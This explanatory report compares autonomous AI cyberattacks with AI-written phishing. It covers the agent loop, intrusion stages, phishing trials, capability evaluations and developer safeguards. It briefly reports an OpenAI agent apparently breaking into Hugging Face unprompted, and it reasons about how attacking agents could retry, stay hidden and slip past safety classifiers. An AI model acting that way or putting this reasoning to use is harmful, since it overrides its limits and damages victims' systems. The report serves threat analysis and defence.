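# Autonomous AI cyberattacks and how they differ from AI-written phishing

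## What is an autonomous AI cyberattack?

An autonomous AI cyberattack is a break-in on computer systems in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most or all of the technical steps without a person directing each one. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It takes an action, then uses the result to choose the next one. The definition excludes phishing messages written by AI, which are the most familiar criminal use of language models. These are emails and texts that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. The definition also excludes AI-assisted attacks, in which people direct the attack and use AI for particular tasks.

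Attacks that fully meet the definition are very recent. As of September 2026, Google had seen agents coordinate parts of attacks under human direction, but no complete autonomous attack outside the laboratory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On November 16, Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what the company's analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end.

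### The stages of an intrusion

Human intruders and programs face much the same problems in any network. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains the standard public list of these problems, a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. It groups the methods under fifteen "tactics", each of which is an immediate goal, such as getting a password. Analysts call the whole sequence of steps, from first contact with a target to the attacker's final goal, the attack chain.

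An imaginary company has a public website, a few hundred laptops and a customer database. Each of its machines is an endpoint, meaning a device or server on a network. An intruder starts from outside, gathering information about the company (reconnaissance) and assembling what the operation will need (resource development). The intruder then gets into the network (initial access).

One common way into a system is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor knows of it or has a fix. Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Attackers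 can also exploit flaws that have a fix, since many organizations are slow to install it. The other common way in is to log in with credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access. Phishing is one way to get them. Once inside, the intruder runs their own code, a step called execution.

Suppose the attackers have broken into the web server. They now have to work out what else is on the network (discovery). They also want to keep their access (persistence) and maintain a connection to the machine so they can control it from outside (command and control). The account they have taken over probably has few rights, perhaps enough to change web pages but not to read the database, so they look for higher permissions (privilege escalation) and other people's account names and passwords (credential access).

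Lateral movement is the spread from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that this often means pivoting through several systems and accounts. An intruder may install remote-access software or use legitimate credentials with the network's own tools, which can be harder to spot. Network layouts differ a good deal, so a plan drawn up beforehand is of limited use here. In the imaginary company, the route ends at the customer database. There the intruder gathers the data (collection) and steals it (exfiltration), or manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems (impact). Impact includes ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment.

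At any point, attackers can also hide their actions among normal activity (stealth) or break the security tools themselves (defense impairment). These were a single tactic until MITRE split them in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026), so older studies count fourteen tactics. The order above can also vary. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains that the framework leaves its tactics unordered because attackers change the sequence to suit the target and their own skills and resources.

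### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything on a computer it needs a program around it, the harness, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the machine the agent is working on, and the user's request.
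2. The model responds either with a final message or with a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the response is a tool request, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can take the new information into account and try again.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool request. One instruction from a person can lead to hundreds of tool requests before then.

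The same loop can be used to break into computer systems as well as to write software. The model sees error messages as well as successful results, so a failed attempt can shape the next one. This is useful in a break-in because most of what an intruder tries does not work the first time. Attackers do use ordinary coding agents. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% of the people behind them had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

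The harness determines much of what an agent can do. Its tools determine what the model can reach, and it sets the agent's permissions, including which folders the agent may change and when it must stop and ask a person. The harness also manages memory, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. A more elaborate harness can run several agents together and pass results between them.

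Guru and colleagues call this surrounding software scaffolding, and think it will come to separate dangerous attackers from the rest. The highest-risk actor in their data, the group behind a 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. The group stood out because it had a harness that let the model chain the stages together. In June 2026 ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of chaining. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October added techniques for AI-enabled activity and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

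An attacker does not have to write a harness from scratch, because ready-made agent software can run attacks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls such software "agentic offensive frameworks". It is usually made for penetration testing, in which an organization has someone attack its own systems to find weak points, and some of it is open source.

### Older attacks that ran without people

Cyberattacks that run without a human operator are decades older than language models. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It reached thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. In May 2017 another worm, WannaCry, spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, encrypting files and demanding ransom. Both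 attacks would count as autonomous if the word meant only "without people".

The Morris worm and WannaCry, though, could only follow steps their programmers had fixed in advance. The Morris worm had a few ways to break in and ran only on two families of machines. Morris also programmed it to install itself one time in seven on computers that already appeared to have a copy. Copies accumulated until machines stopped working, and the worm could not correct the mistake. Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. The outbreak stalled when a security researcher registered the address. WannaCry could not remove the check, though a human intruder could have done so in minutes.

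*Automation* usually means carrying out predefined tasks without a person. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI in cybersecurity, reserves *autonomy* for systems that adapt to situations nobody explicitly programmed. The distinction comes from robotics. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) applies it to security products and warns that tools sold as autonomous are often only automated, and fail when they encounter something outside their programming. The same caution applies to headlines that call an attack autonomous.

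Real systems can mix the two. The attack that Google reported in November 2026 used a system its analysts named exploit_agent. As Otto describes it, the system continually compares widely used software before and after each vendor's fix, infers the flaw from the change, drafts an exploit and runs it. These steps follow a fixed order, as they would in a worm, but the system writes a new exploit each time, which no earlier worm could do.

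To adapt, an agent has to call a model for every decision, which takes time and money, whereas a worm needs very little of either to attack each new victim. A worm may therefore still be the quicker way to hit many identical machines. Unlike a worm, an agent does not have to copy itself. It can stay on the attacker's own computer and work on one target for days.

### Degrees of autonomy

Published scales divide the range from chatbot to unattended attacker in different ways. *Cybersecurity AI* proposes six levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, has three categories, based on whether AI generates material for an attack, augments the attack while it runs, or orchestrates it. Four degrees are enough to sort the cases in this report. They differ mainly in what people still have to do and in whether there is a human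 in the loop, a person who must approve or choose a step before it happens.

| Degree | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers questions | Run everything themselves, using the advice or code they get | The ransomware group The Gentlemen appears to have used chatbots to help develop its tools (Sophos) |
| AI does single tasks | Plan the attack and carry out the rest | LameHug, malware used against Ukrainian government targets, had a model write its commands for each machine (Sophos) |
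| AI runs stages with human approval | Set the direction and approve the important steps | The 2025 espionage campaign, against about thirty targets (Guru and colleagues) |
| AI runs unattended | Build the system, start it and collect the results | exploit_agent, November 2026 (Otto) |

Most of the misuse that Guru and colleagues examined falls near the top of the table. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used AI to develop tools for attacks, mainly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Four in five had a coding agent, so having an agent evidently doesn't mean letting it run a break-in. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and excludes anyone who relied on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

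The table does not rank skill, because an agent's autonomy can differ from its skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that the developer chooses this. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, while a weaker one can work alone if the job is simple and well defined. On this view, an attacker could go from approving each stage to approving none by changing the harness and keeping the same model. The attack might go worse, since nobody would be there to catch the agent's mistakes. Otto reports that Google's analysts found that tools like exploit_agent give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

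"Unattended" is a weaker claim than "fully autonomous" as some researchers use the phrase. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Google's statement can also be true, because exploit_agent did one kind of job without supervision, while the top level in one of the surveyed scales requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. *CAI Fluency* calls its own top level, where AI handles every security task in all conditions, an aspiration.

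Even when an attack runs unattended, a person normally still chooses the goal. Sophos compares the human in an AI-orchestrated attack to a passenger who sets the destination. The code behind exploit_agent included a configuration file with instructions in Russian on where to enter access keys, so somebody had to set the system up. The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests that somebody had also narrowed down the targets. The known exceptions come from AI developers' own agents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without anyone aiming it at a specific target.

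## How does it differ from AI-written phishing?

However well a language model writes a phishing email, the attack works only if someone at the target company believes the email and clicks a link, enters a password or opens a file. In an autonomous AI cyberattack, the model sends commands to a computer, which runs them without anyone at the company having to act.

### One company, two attacks

Suppose a criminal uses AI to phish the imaginary company of the previous section. A model collects public information about each member of the finance department and writes each of them a different email. An accounts clerk gets one that seems to come from a supplier. She follows the link and types her password into a fake sign-in page. The criminal carries out the rest of the attack without the model. The next morning, the criminal logs in as the clerk, reads her emails about unpaid invoices and sends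 a customer new bank details for the payment.

An autonomous attack on the same company might start at its website. An agent works out what software the site runs and tries a known flaw, but the company has already fixed it. The agent reads the error message, looks elsewhere, and gets in through an older flaw on a forgotten test server. Its account there cannot read the customer database, so it searches the server for credentials and finds a password that an administrator left in a file. It uses the password to move to another machine, and by evening it has copied the database. Mistakes by people at the company helped the agent, but it did not have to deceive anyone.

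| | AI-written phishing | Autonomous AI cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI's output acts on | A person's judgement | Software, accounts and machines |
| Whether the AI sees the result and adapts | Often not, or only when someone clicks or replies | After every action |
| Weakness used | Trust, habit, hurry | Software flaws, careless setup, exposed credentials |
| What limits scale | Spam filters, cautious readers, the work of using what people give away | Weak points within reach, the cost of running the model, the agent's own errors |
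| How fast harm follows | Once someone falls for the message and the attacker uses the access | As fast as the agent can work |
| Traces | The message, the sender's address, the linked page, an unusual login | Records of connections, commands and logins on the machines |

Autonomous cyberattacks and AI-written phishing differ in how much they can adapt. A model writing a mass email has nothing to react to, but one running a scam by chat sees each reply and adjusts to it, much as an agent inside a network reacts to an error. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that models can hold long, trust-building conversations with many people at once. However, a victim may take days to answer, or may grow suspicious and stop, whereas a server answers within seconds and the agent can usually try again.

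Phishing messages are now easy to send in large numbers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. The campaign was a form of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get money. The criminal still has to get past spam filters and then act on every reply or stolen password. An AI agent costs more per target, but it can continue the attack after it breaks in without a person taking over.

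An agent also does not have to wait for someone to open an email. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a simulation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents completed a whole ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. This was a vendor's simulation, and real attacks were already getting faster. According to the survey, the average time before intruders stole data fell from nine days in 2021 to about two in 2024, with many incidents under an hour.

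Phishing leaves a message that the recipient can report and investigators can study. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI-written text lacks the language habits analysts use to recognize particular groups. But a model's own style can also be a clue. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* describes an earlier detector that used 47 stylistic features to tell GPT-4o's phishing emails from legitimate ones with 96% accuracy, although its developers had only 63 such phishing emails to train it on. An agent that breaks in leaves traces on the machines instead, and exploit_agent's were conspicuous. An agent that logs in with a valid password leaves fewer, because much of what it does can pass for an employee's work.

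### What trials of AI phishing have found

The best-known numbers date from 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who told them their affiliation and field of work and expected to get targeted marketing emails. The researchers built a tool that searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, composed an email and sent it. They assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25 and counted who clicked the link:

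- 12% clicked a generic message adapted from ordinary spam.
- 54% clicked a message by human experts.
- 54% clicked messages that the tool produced alone.
- 56% clicked messages that the tool produced and a person could correct.

In groups this small, one person's click moves the result by four percentage points, so 54% and 56% are effectively the same. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, while the tool wrote a new one for each person. The tool therefore did about as well as one good email that suited its audience. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, reports the same click rates.

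The tool and the experts differed much more clearly in cost. In a test on four people, the team took about 34 minutes per person to do the research and write the email by hand. The tool did the same work for roughly four cents per person. At those rates, personal emails to 300 employees of the imaginary company would take someone 170 hours by hand, or cost $12 with the tool. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) concludes that criminals can now include small and medium-sized firms in campaigns with believable, individual messages, even if no single firm is worth much effort.

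The trial became far better known through Microsoft. In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) stated that 54% of recipients clicked AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard attempts, a factor of 4.5. These appear to be the 2024 trial's results rather than a new measurement, since the percentages are identical and the passage cites no other source. CSIS has since repeated the 4.5 figure as Microsoft's finding and described it as a comparison of AI-generated emails with traditionally crafted ones. The trial does not support that reading, because emails crafted by human experts did exactly as well as the AI's. The factor of 4.5 measures how much better careful, relevant emails do than lightly edited spam, whether a person or an AI writes them.

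*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with lower click rates and a different ranking. The researchers sent test emails to the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's anti-phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, open-weight models on the researchers' own computers processed up to five web pages per person, then wrote a profile and an email. Of the 3,310 people targeted with these personalized emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic message written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got the highest click rate, 24.2%.

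The human expert got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models, but far fewer per hour or per dollar. The expert got 24 clicks from 11 hours and 40 minutes of work, while the models got 330 for about $150. In the 2024 study, AI matched human experts, but those experts had not tailored their email to each recipient, whereas the Braunschweig researcher did.

The advantage of personalization may also be smaller than the gap between 10.0% and 3.7% suggests. Most of the employees who got a generic email were people the researchers had found nothing about online. In small control groups of people with some public information, generic emails reached rates of up to 7.6%, so part of the gap probably comes from differences between the people who got each kind of email. The employees with the most material about them online clicked least, perhaps because the models failed to pick out the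 useful details in longer texts, or because such people are warier of unexpected email.

Several things could explain why the personalized AI emails got 54% in one trial and 10% in the other. The 2024 participants had signed up for emails and told the researchers what they worked on, which made it easy for the tool to find the right person. The staff in Braunschweig had received a warning about phishing tests shortly before the trial. Czybik and colleagues chose their models to imitate an attacker of moderate means. However, the university's spam filter let all their emails through, which criminals cannot count on. Both trials used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the AI rates would probably be higher today.

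Other results are closer to the lower figure or don't settle whether AI or human writers are better. In Heiding and Lermen's 2025 study, AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written and human-written emails on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university and found that the AI-written emails could be as effective as the human-written ones.

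Some newer studies ask people about phishing emails instead of trying to trick them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked compared with real phishing emails, because an attack on real targets would raise serious ethical problems. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do if they received such a message. These answers help explain why an email convinces people, but people judging an email for a study read it more closely than someone clearing an inbox before a meeting.

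A click is also only the start of an attack. The link led to a survey in the 2024 trial and to a page of advice about phishing in the Braunschweig trial. A real attacker would still need the person to enter a password or approve a login, and would then have to use that access. Neither trial tested these steps, so even a click rate of 54% doesn't show that an AI could carry out the rest of the break-in.

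### When an agent runs the phishing

AI phishing can involve much more than writing. The 2024 tool searched for information, decided when it had enough, sent the emails and recorded who clicked so that it could improve later messages. In 2025 the security company Symantec tried something similar with Operator, an early general-purpose OpenAI agent that could use a web browser. Symantec's *AI* describes how its researchers asked Operator to find the person who held a certain job at their own company and email that person a script that collected information about the computer. Operator identified the right employee and worked out an email address that was not public. It read several web pages about scripting before it wrote the script, then sent it with a reasonably convincing request to run it.

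Operator acted as a true AI agent here, but the script could do nothing unless the employee ran it, and Operator had no role after that. Symantec's researchers treated a real break-in as a separate, future possibility, in which an attacker tells an agent to breach a named company and lets it choose the steps.

Agents of this kind may also be more persuasive than a single request to a chatbot. According to Security Buzz's *AI Phishing Agents Now Outsmart Human Red Teams*, the security company Hoxhunt has tested AI against its human red teams (specialists who attack an organization with its permission) since 2023. In 2024 the red teams still did better against targets with more than six months of training. By March 2025 Hoxhunt's phishing agent was 24% more effective than the red teams across all levels of experience. Hoxhunt ran the test on its own agent. It also changed its method after the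 2023 round, which used a single prompt, so the improvement reflects a better harness as well as better models.

Criminals have automated phishing too. In early 2026 the security company Huntress found EvilTokens, an AI-powered phishing service that its makers offer to other criminals. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* counts 344 victim organizations in a single wave, with no two messages alike. The service exploits a genuine Microsoft sign-in process for devices on which typing a password is awkward, so it needs no malware or fake login page. The victim enters a code from the attacker on a real Microsoft page and passes the usual security checks, and the attacker receives a token, a digital pass to the account. Huntress' *Social Engineering Leveled Up. Has Your Security Program?* adds that the token opened the victim's email, files and chats, and kept working even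 after a password reset.

Huntress saw nearly fifteen times as many attacks of this type in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). The company linked much of the rise to subscription services, and its chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that customers no longer need to be systems engineers. In these accounts, AI personalizes the messages, while the kit's software captures the tokens and helps the customer manage the stolen access. Software that handles every token the same way is automated rather than autonomous, and the customer decides what to do in the victim's account.

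### Where the line falls

Phishing and break-ins overlap because an intruder needs a way in, and fooling an employee is a common one. Microsoft found that 28% of the breaches its incident responders investigated began with phishing or other social engineering, meaning any deception of people to gain access or money. Another 18% began with unpatched web-facing systems, and 12% with exposed remote services. CSIS reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that many succeed with stolen or leaked credentials. An AI agent attacking real companies will therefore often start with a password that somebody gave away.

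Suppose the accounts clerk's password goes to an AI agent instead of a person. The agent logs in as the clerk, looks through the shared folders she can open, and finds credentials for a reporting tool, which it uses to reach the customer database. The phishing email is the same as before, but an AI chose every step that followed, so this is an autonomous AI cyberattack that used phishing to get in. It would still be one if a person had written the email or if the criminal had bought the password.

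An attack is autonomous if an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps inside the victim's systems, whether or not it began with a phishing message. If people or fixed software take over once the victim has responded, the AI's contribution was phishing, even if an agent found the victims and wrote and sent every email unaided. Symantec's demonstration and EvilTokens are both examples of AI phishing.

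An AI agent can do more than write phishing messages and still fall short of an autonomous attack. TechRadar's *Agentic AI*, an opinion piece, describes a test in which the agent Operator received an email address and a public list of breached passwords, tried them on several popular online services and got into one account. It sent no message and acted directly on login pages. Criminals have long done this without AI. Microsoft reports that more than 97% of attacks on people's accounts consist of guessing passwords, mostly in bulk. An agent that stops at the login has also completed only one step of a break-in, while the definition of an autonomous attack requires most or all of them.

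Business email compromise is harder to classify. It matters because Microsoft found that it was a more frequent outcome of attacks (21%) than ransomware (16%). An agent might enter a clerk's mailbox, read her correspondence, pick out an unpaid invoice and email the customer new bank details. The customer will send the money only if they believe the email, so the last step is social engineering. But the attack is still an autonomous intrusion, because the agent logged in to the account, searched it and decided what to use without a person directing it.

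## What would an AI agent need in order to carry out an attack?

An agent that carries out a break-in alone needs several quite different skills, and a weakness in any of them can end the attack. The agent in the previous section broke into the imaginary company through a forgotten test server and stole the customer database. The table lists what such an agent has to do and one way each part could go wrong.

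| What the agent has to do | How the attack could fail |
|---|---|
| Find a weakness | It checks the main website, where the company has fixed every known flaw, and never notices the test server |
| Make use of the weakness | It recognizes the old flaw on the test server but cannot produce an exploit that works |
| Plan over many steps | It gets onto the server, collects whatever is there and never works towards the database |
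| Recover from errors | A command fails, and it repeats the command with small changes until its budget runs out |
| Keep track of what it has learned | It finds the administrator's password, but the password has dropped out of its memory by the time a machine asks for it |
| Judge its own results | It copies an old practice database full of invented customers and reports success |
| Avoid detection | Its searching sets off an alarm, and someone unplugs the server |
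| Coordinate with other agents | One agent finds the password, but the agent that needs it never receives it |

A single agent may be enough to attack a small company, so coordination matters mainly in larger operations. The attacker also needs access to a model that can do all this and won't refuse.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. Many flaws only let an intruder crash a program. To take over a machine, the intruder usually has to make the program run their own code. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how close a model gets to doing this. It gives the model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, so the model doesn't have to find them.

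The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran this test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 an overall score of 32%, all of it partial credit for the earlier stages. The most capable models got their own code to run on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, but K3 never did, so an attacker who needed full control of the browser would have got nothing usable from it.

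An agent that logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit, and the weakness it has to find may be a password in a file or a badly configured account. If the target has no known flaws, the agent has to discover one. Until recently, that required highly skilled people and could take months. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model could do it on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that Astra found two zero-days during testing and combined them. Finding and using flaws is therefore no longer the obvious obstacle for the strongest models that it was in 2025.

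### Staying on course

The steps of a break-in depend on one another, and the agent discovers the network's layout only as it goes. It has to keep track of the final goal while choosing intermediate ones, and abandon routes that don't work. When an agent gets stuck, the cause can be hard to identify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that an agent may stall in a simulated network because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

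Google DeepMind saw failures of both kinds in an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave it 50 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. The model often made small errors in its commands, such as using a wrong option or a setting that did not exist. These errors caused the most trouble in tasks with many steps. The model also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of something that had already failed.

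When the harness shortens the history of a long job, the agent loses any detail left out of the shorter version unless the harness has stored it elsewhere. Models can now take in more text before this happens. Moonshot's October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is more text than several long novels, but a large company's files and system records contain far more, and the agent still has to find the one line in them that matters.

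A good harness can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in a basic harness with the best combinations of model and harness on a software engineering test. In late 2024, the more elaborate harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap was smaller in AISI's latest tests, perhaps because newer models do more of the planning themselves, or because the test had become too easy to show a difference.

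An agent would need to tell whether its actions had worked, which is harder in a real attack than in most tests. In a capture-the-flag task, finding the hidden string proves that the attack worked, and a coding agent can run the program it has just written. An agent in an unfamiliar network has no such check. A file called "customers" may hold test data, and a login may succeed on a machine that has nothing to do with the target. If no one is supervising the agent, it will base its next steps on the mistake.

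### Staying hidden and working in numbers

An agent would need to stay hidden, because defenders who notice it can cut off the machine and change the passwords, forcing it to start again or give up. In DeepMind's tests, the model did best at hiding. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution, compared with about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that hiding depended less on long sequences of exactly correct commands.

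Solving a puzzle about hiding is much easier than staying hidden in a company where people and security software are looking for intruders. AISI's simulated networks don't test this, since they have no active defenders and impose no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Stealth also trades off against speed. An agent that can steal its target data in twenty minutes may not need to hide, whereas one used to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay unnoticed the whole time. In the November 2026 attack with exploit_agent, speed took priority over stealth.

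Using several agents can save time. An agent that works on one thing at a time takes longer in proportion to the number of steps. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents in general and addresses it by running many of them in parallel. In a break-in, one agent could search the file server while others examined the laptops. They would have to share what they found and avoid disrupting each other's work, since one agent might change a password that another was using. More agents also create more activity for defenders to notice.

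### Why small error rates matter

One of AISI's simulated company networks takes 32 steps from first access to the final goal. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*^32. Cutting an agent's error rate per step from 5% to 1% would then raise its chance of finishing from about 19% to about 72%.

This formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed step rarely ends an attack. If a password doesn't work, the agent can try something else. The next table shows the chance of completing 32 steps if the agent notices each failure and can try again, and every attempt is equally likely to work.

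| Chance that one attempt at a step succeeds | One attempt per step | Up to two attempts | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% | 93% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter more than its ability to avoid them. An agent that fails 30% of the time but can try each step five times is more likely to complete an attack than one that fails 1% of the time and can try each step only once.

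An agent is also more likely to succeed if it can try alternative routes. If it has a 19% chance of reaching the database by one route and the same chance by another, unrelated route, its chance of succeeding by at least one is about 34%. Criminals who don't mind whom they rob can also attack many companies. At a success rate of only 3%, an agent that attacks 100 similar companies would break into three on average.

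Retries help less when the attempts fail for the same reason. A model that doesn't understand a type of system may fail on it five times out of five. The loops in DeepMind's tests were failures of this sort. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits for real agents, whose failures tend to cluster at the hard steps.

The simple formula overestimates an agent's chance of success when some errors go undetected. Suppose 99% of an agent's steps appear to succeed, but 2% of those apparent successes are false. The agent may have the wrong file, for example, or a new account may lack the rights the agent thinks it has. The true success rate per step is then about 97%, and the chance of completing 32 steps falls from 72% to 38%. Retries cannot solve this, because the agent has no reason to repeat a step that seems to have worked. Even if it could retry every visible failure without limit,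 its chance of completing all 32 steps correctly would be only about 52%.

Each extra attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts at each step needs about 46 attempts to get through the 32 steps. If defenders spot one attempt in a hundred, that agent has about a 63% chance of staying unseen, compared with 72% for an agent that never has to retry. The test networks leave out this risk, so an agent can retry there more freely than it could against a well-defended company.

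### Which stages AI makes cheaper

AI can change attacks without running them from start to finish, by making an expensive stage cheap. DeepMind built its 2025 framework to measure this effect. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues propose keeping a basket of typical attacks and estimating how much each new AI model lowers their cost, much as a statistics office tracks inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month.

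To fill the basket, the team analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by people in over 20 countries, along with Google's records of past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which floods a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
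- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers

They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time and money. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen famous attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. They estimated the working days and direct expenses a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. The stages come from the defence company Lockheed Martin's model of attacks, which is older and less detailed than ATT&CK.

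| Stage | Bottleneck in how many of the 13 attacks | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization: preparing the exploit or malware | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery: getting it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation: making use of the flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Installation: securing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control: directing the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
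| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 5 | 18% |

On these figures, an AI that made only weaponization free would cut the cost of an attack by about a third, while one that made only installation free would cut it by 3%. An AI that scores high on a hacking test may therefore do little to lower the cost of an attack if the skill tested was already cheap.

The team chose the thirteen attacks for their very high impact, so the estimates describe exceptional cases. A single case can also distort the averages. The last stage costs $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage operation that reached its victims through a software supplier. Ordinary criminals who buy a stolen password skip most of the weaponization cost, so AI would save them money elsewhere, perhaps in sorting through what they steal.

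The 50 tasks in DeepMind's test set came from the company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The tasks covered exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking small simulated networks, and the model could issue up to 30 commands in each. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. The team concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

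That conclusion was about a model that is now nearly two years old, so the score is more dated than the framework, which still shows which kinds of progress matter most. By mid-2026 the best models were writing working exploits for about half of the flaws in ExploitBench. Preparing exploits is part of the most expensive stage in DeepMind's estimates, so a fall in cost there would change the economics of high-end attacks most.

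### Getting past the developers

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' systems, where attackers face safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs (classifiers) that check for misuse, and ban accounts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer requests on some risky topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and sometimes the requests were harmless. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra can pause or stop a task they flag. Fried reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security.

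Safeguards have more chances to catch an autonomous attack than a phishing email. One request can produce a convincing email, while a break-in may take hundreds. If a safeguard caught one request in a hundred at random, and each catch ended the attacker's access, an agent that made 300 requests would have only a 5% chance of finishing. But in practice, a safeguard that misses one harmless-looking step will probably miss similar ones, and an attacker who is caught may return with a new account.

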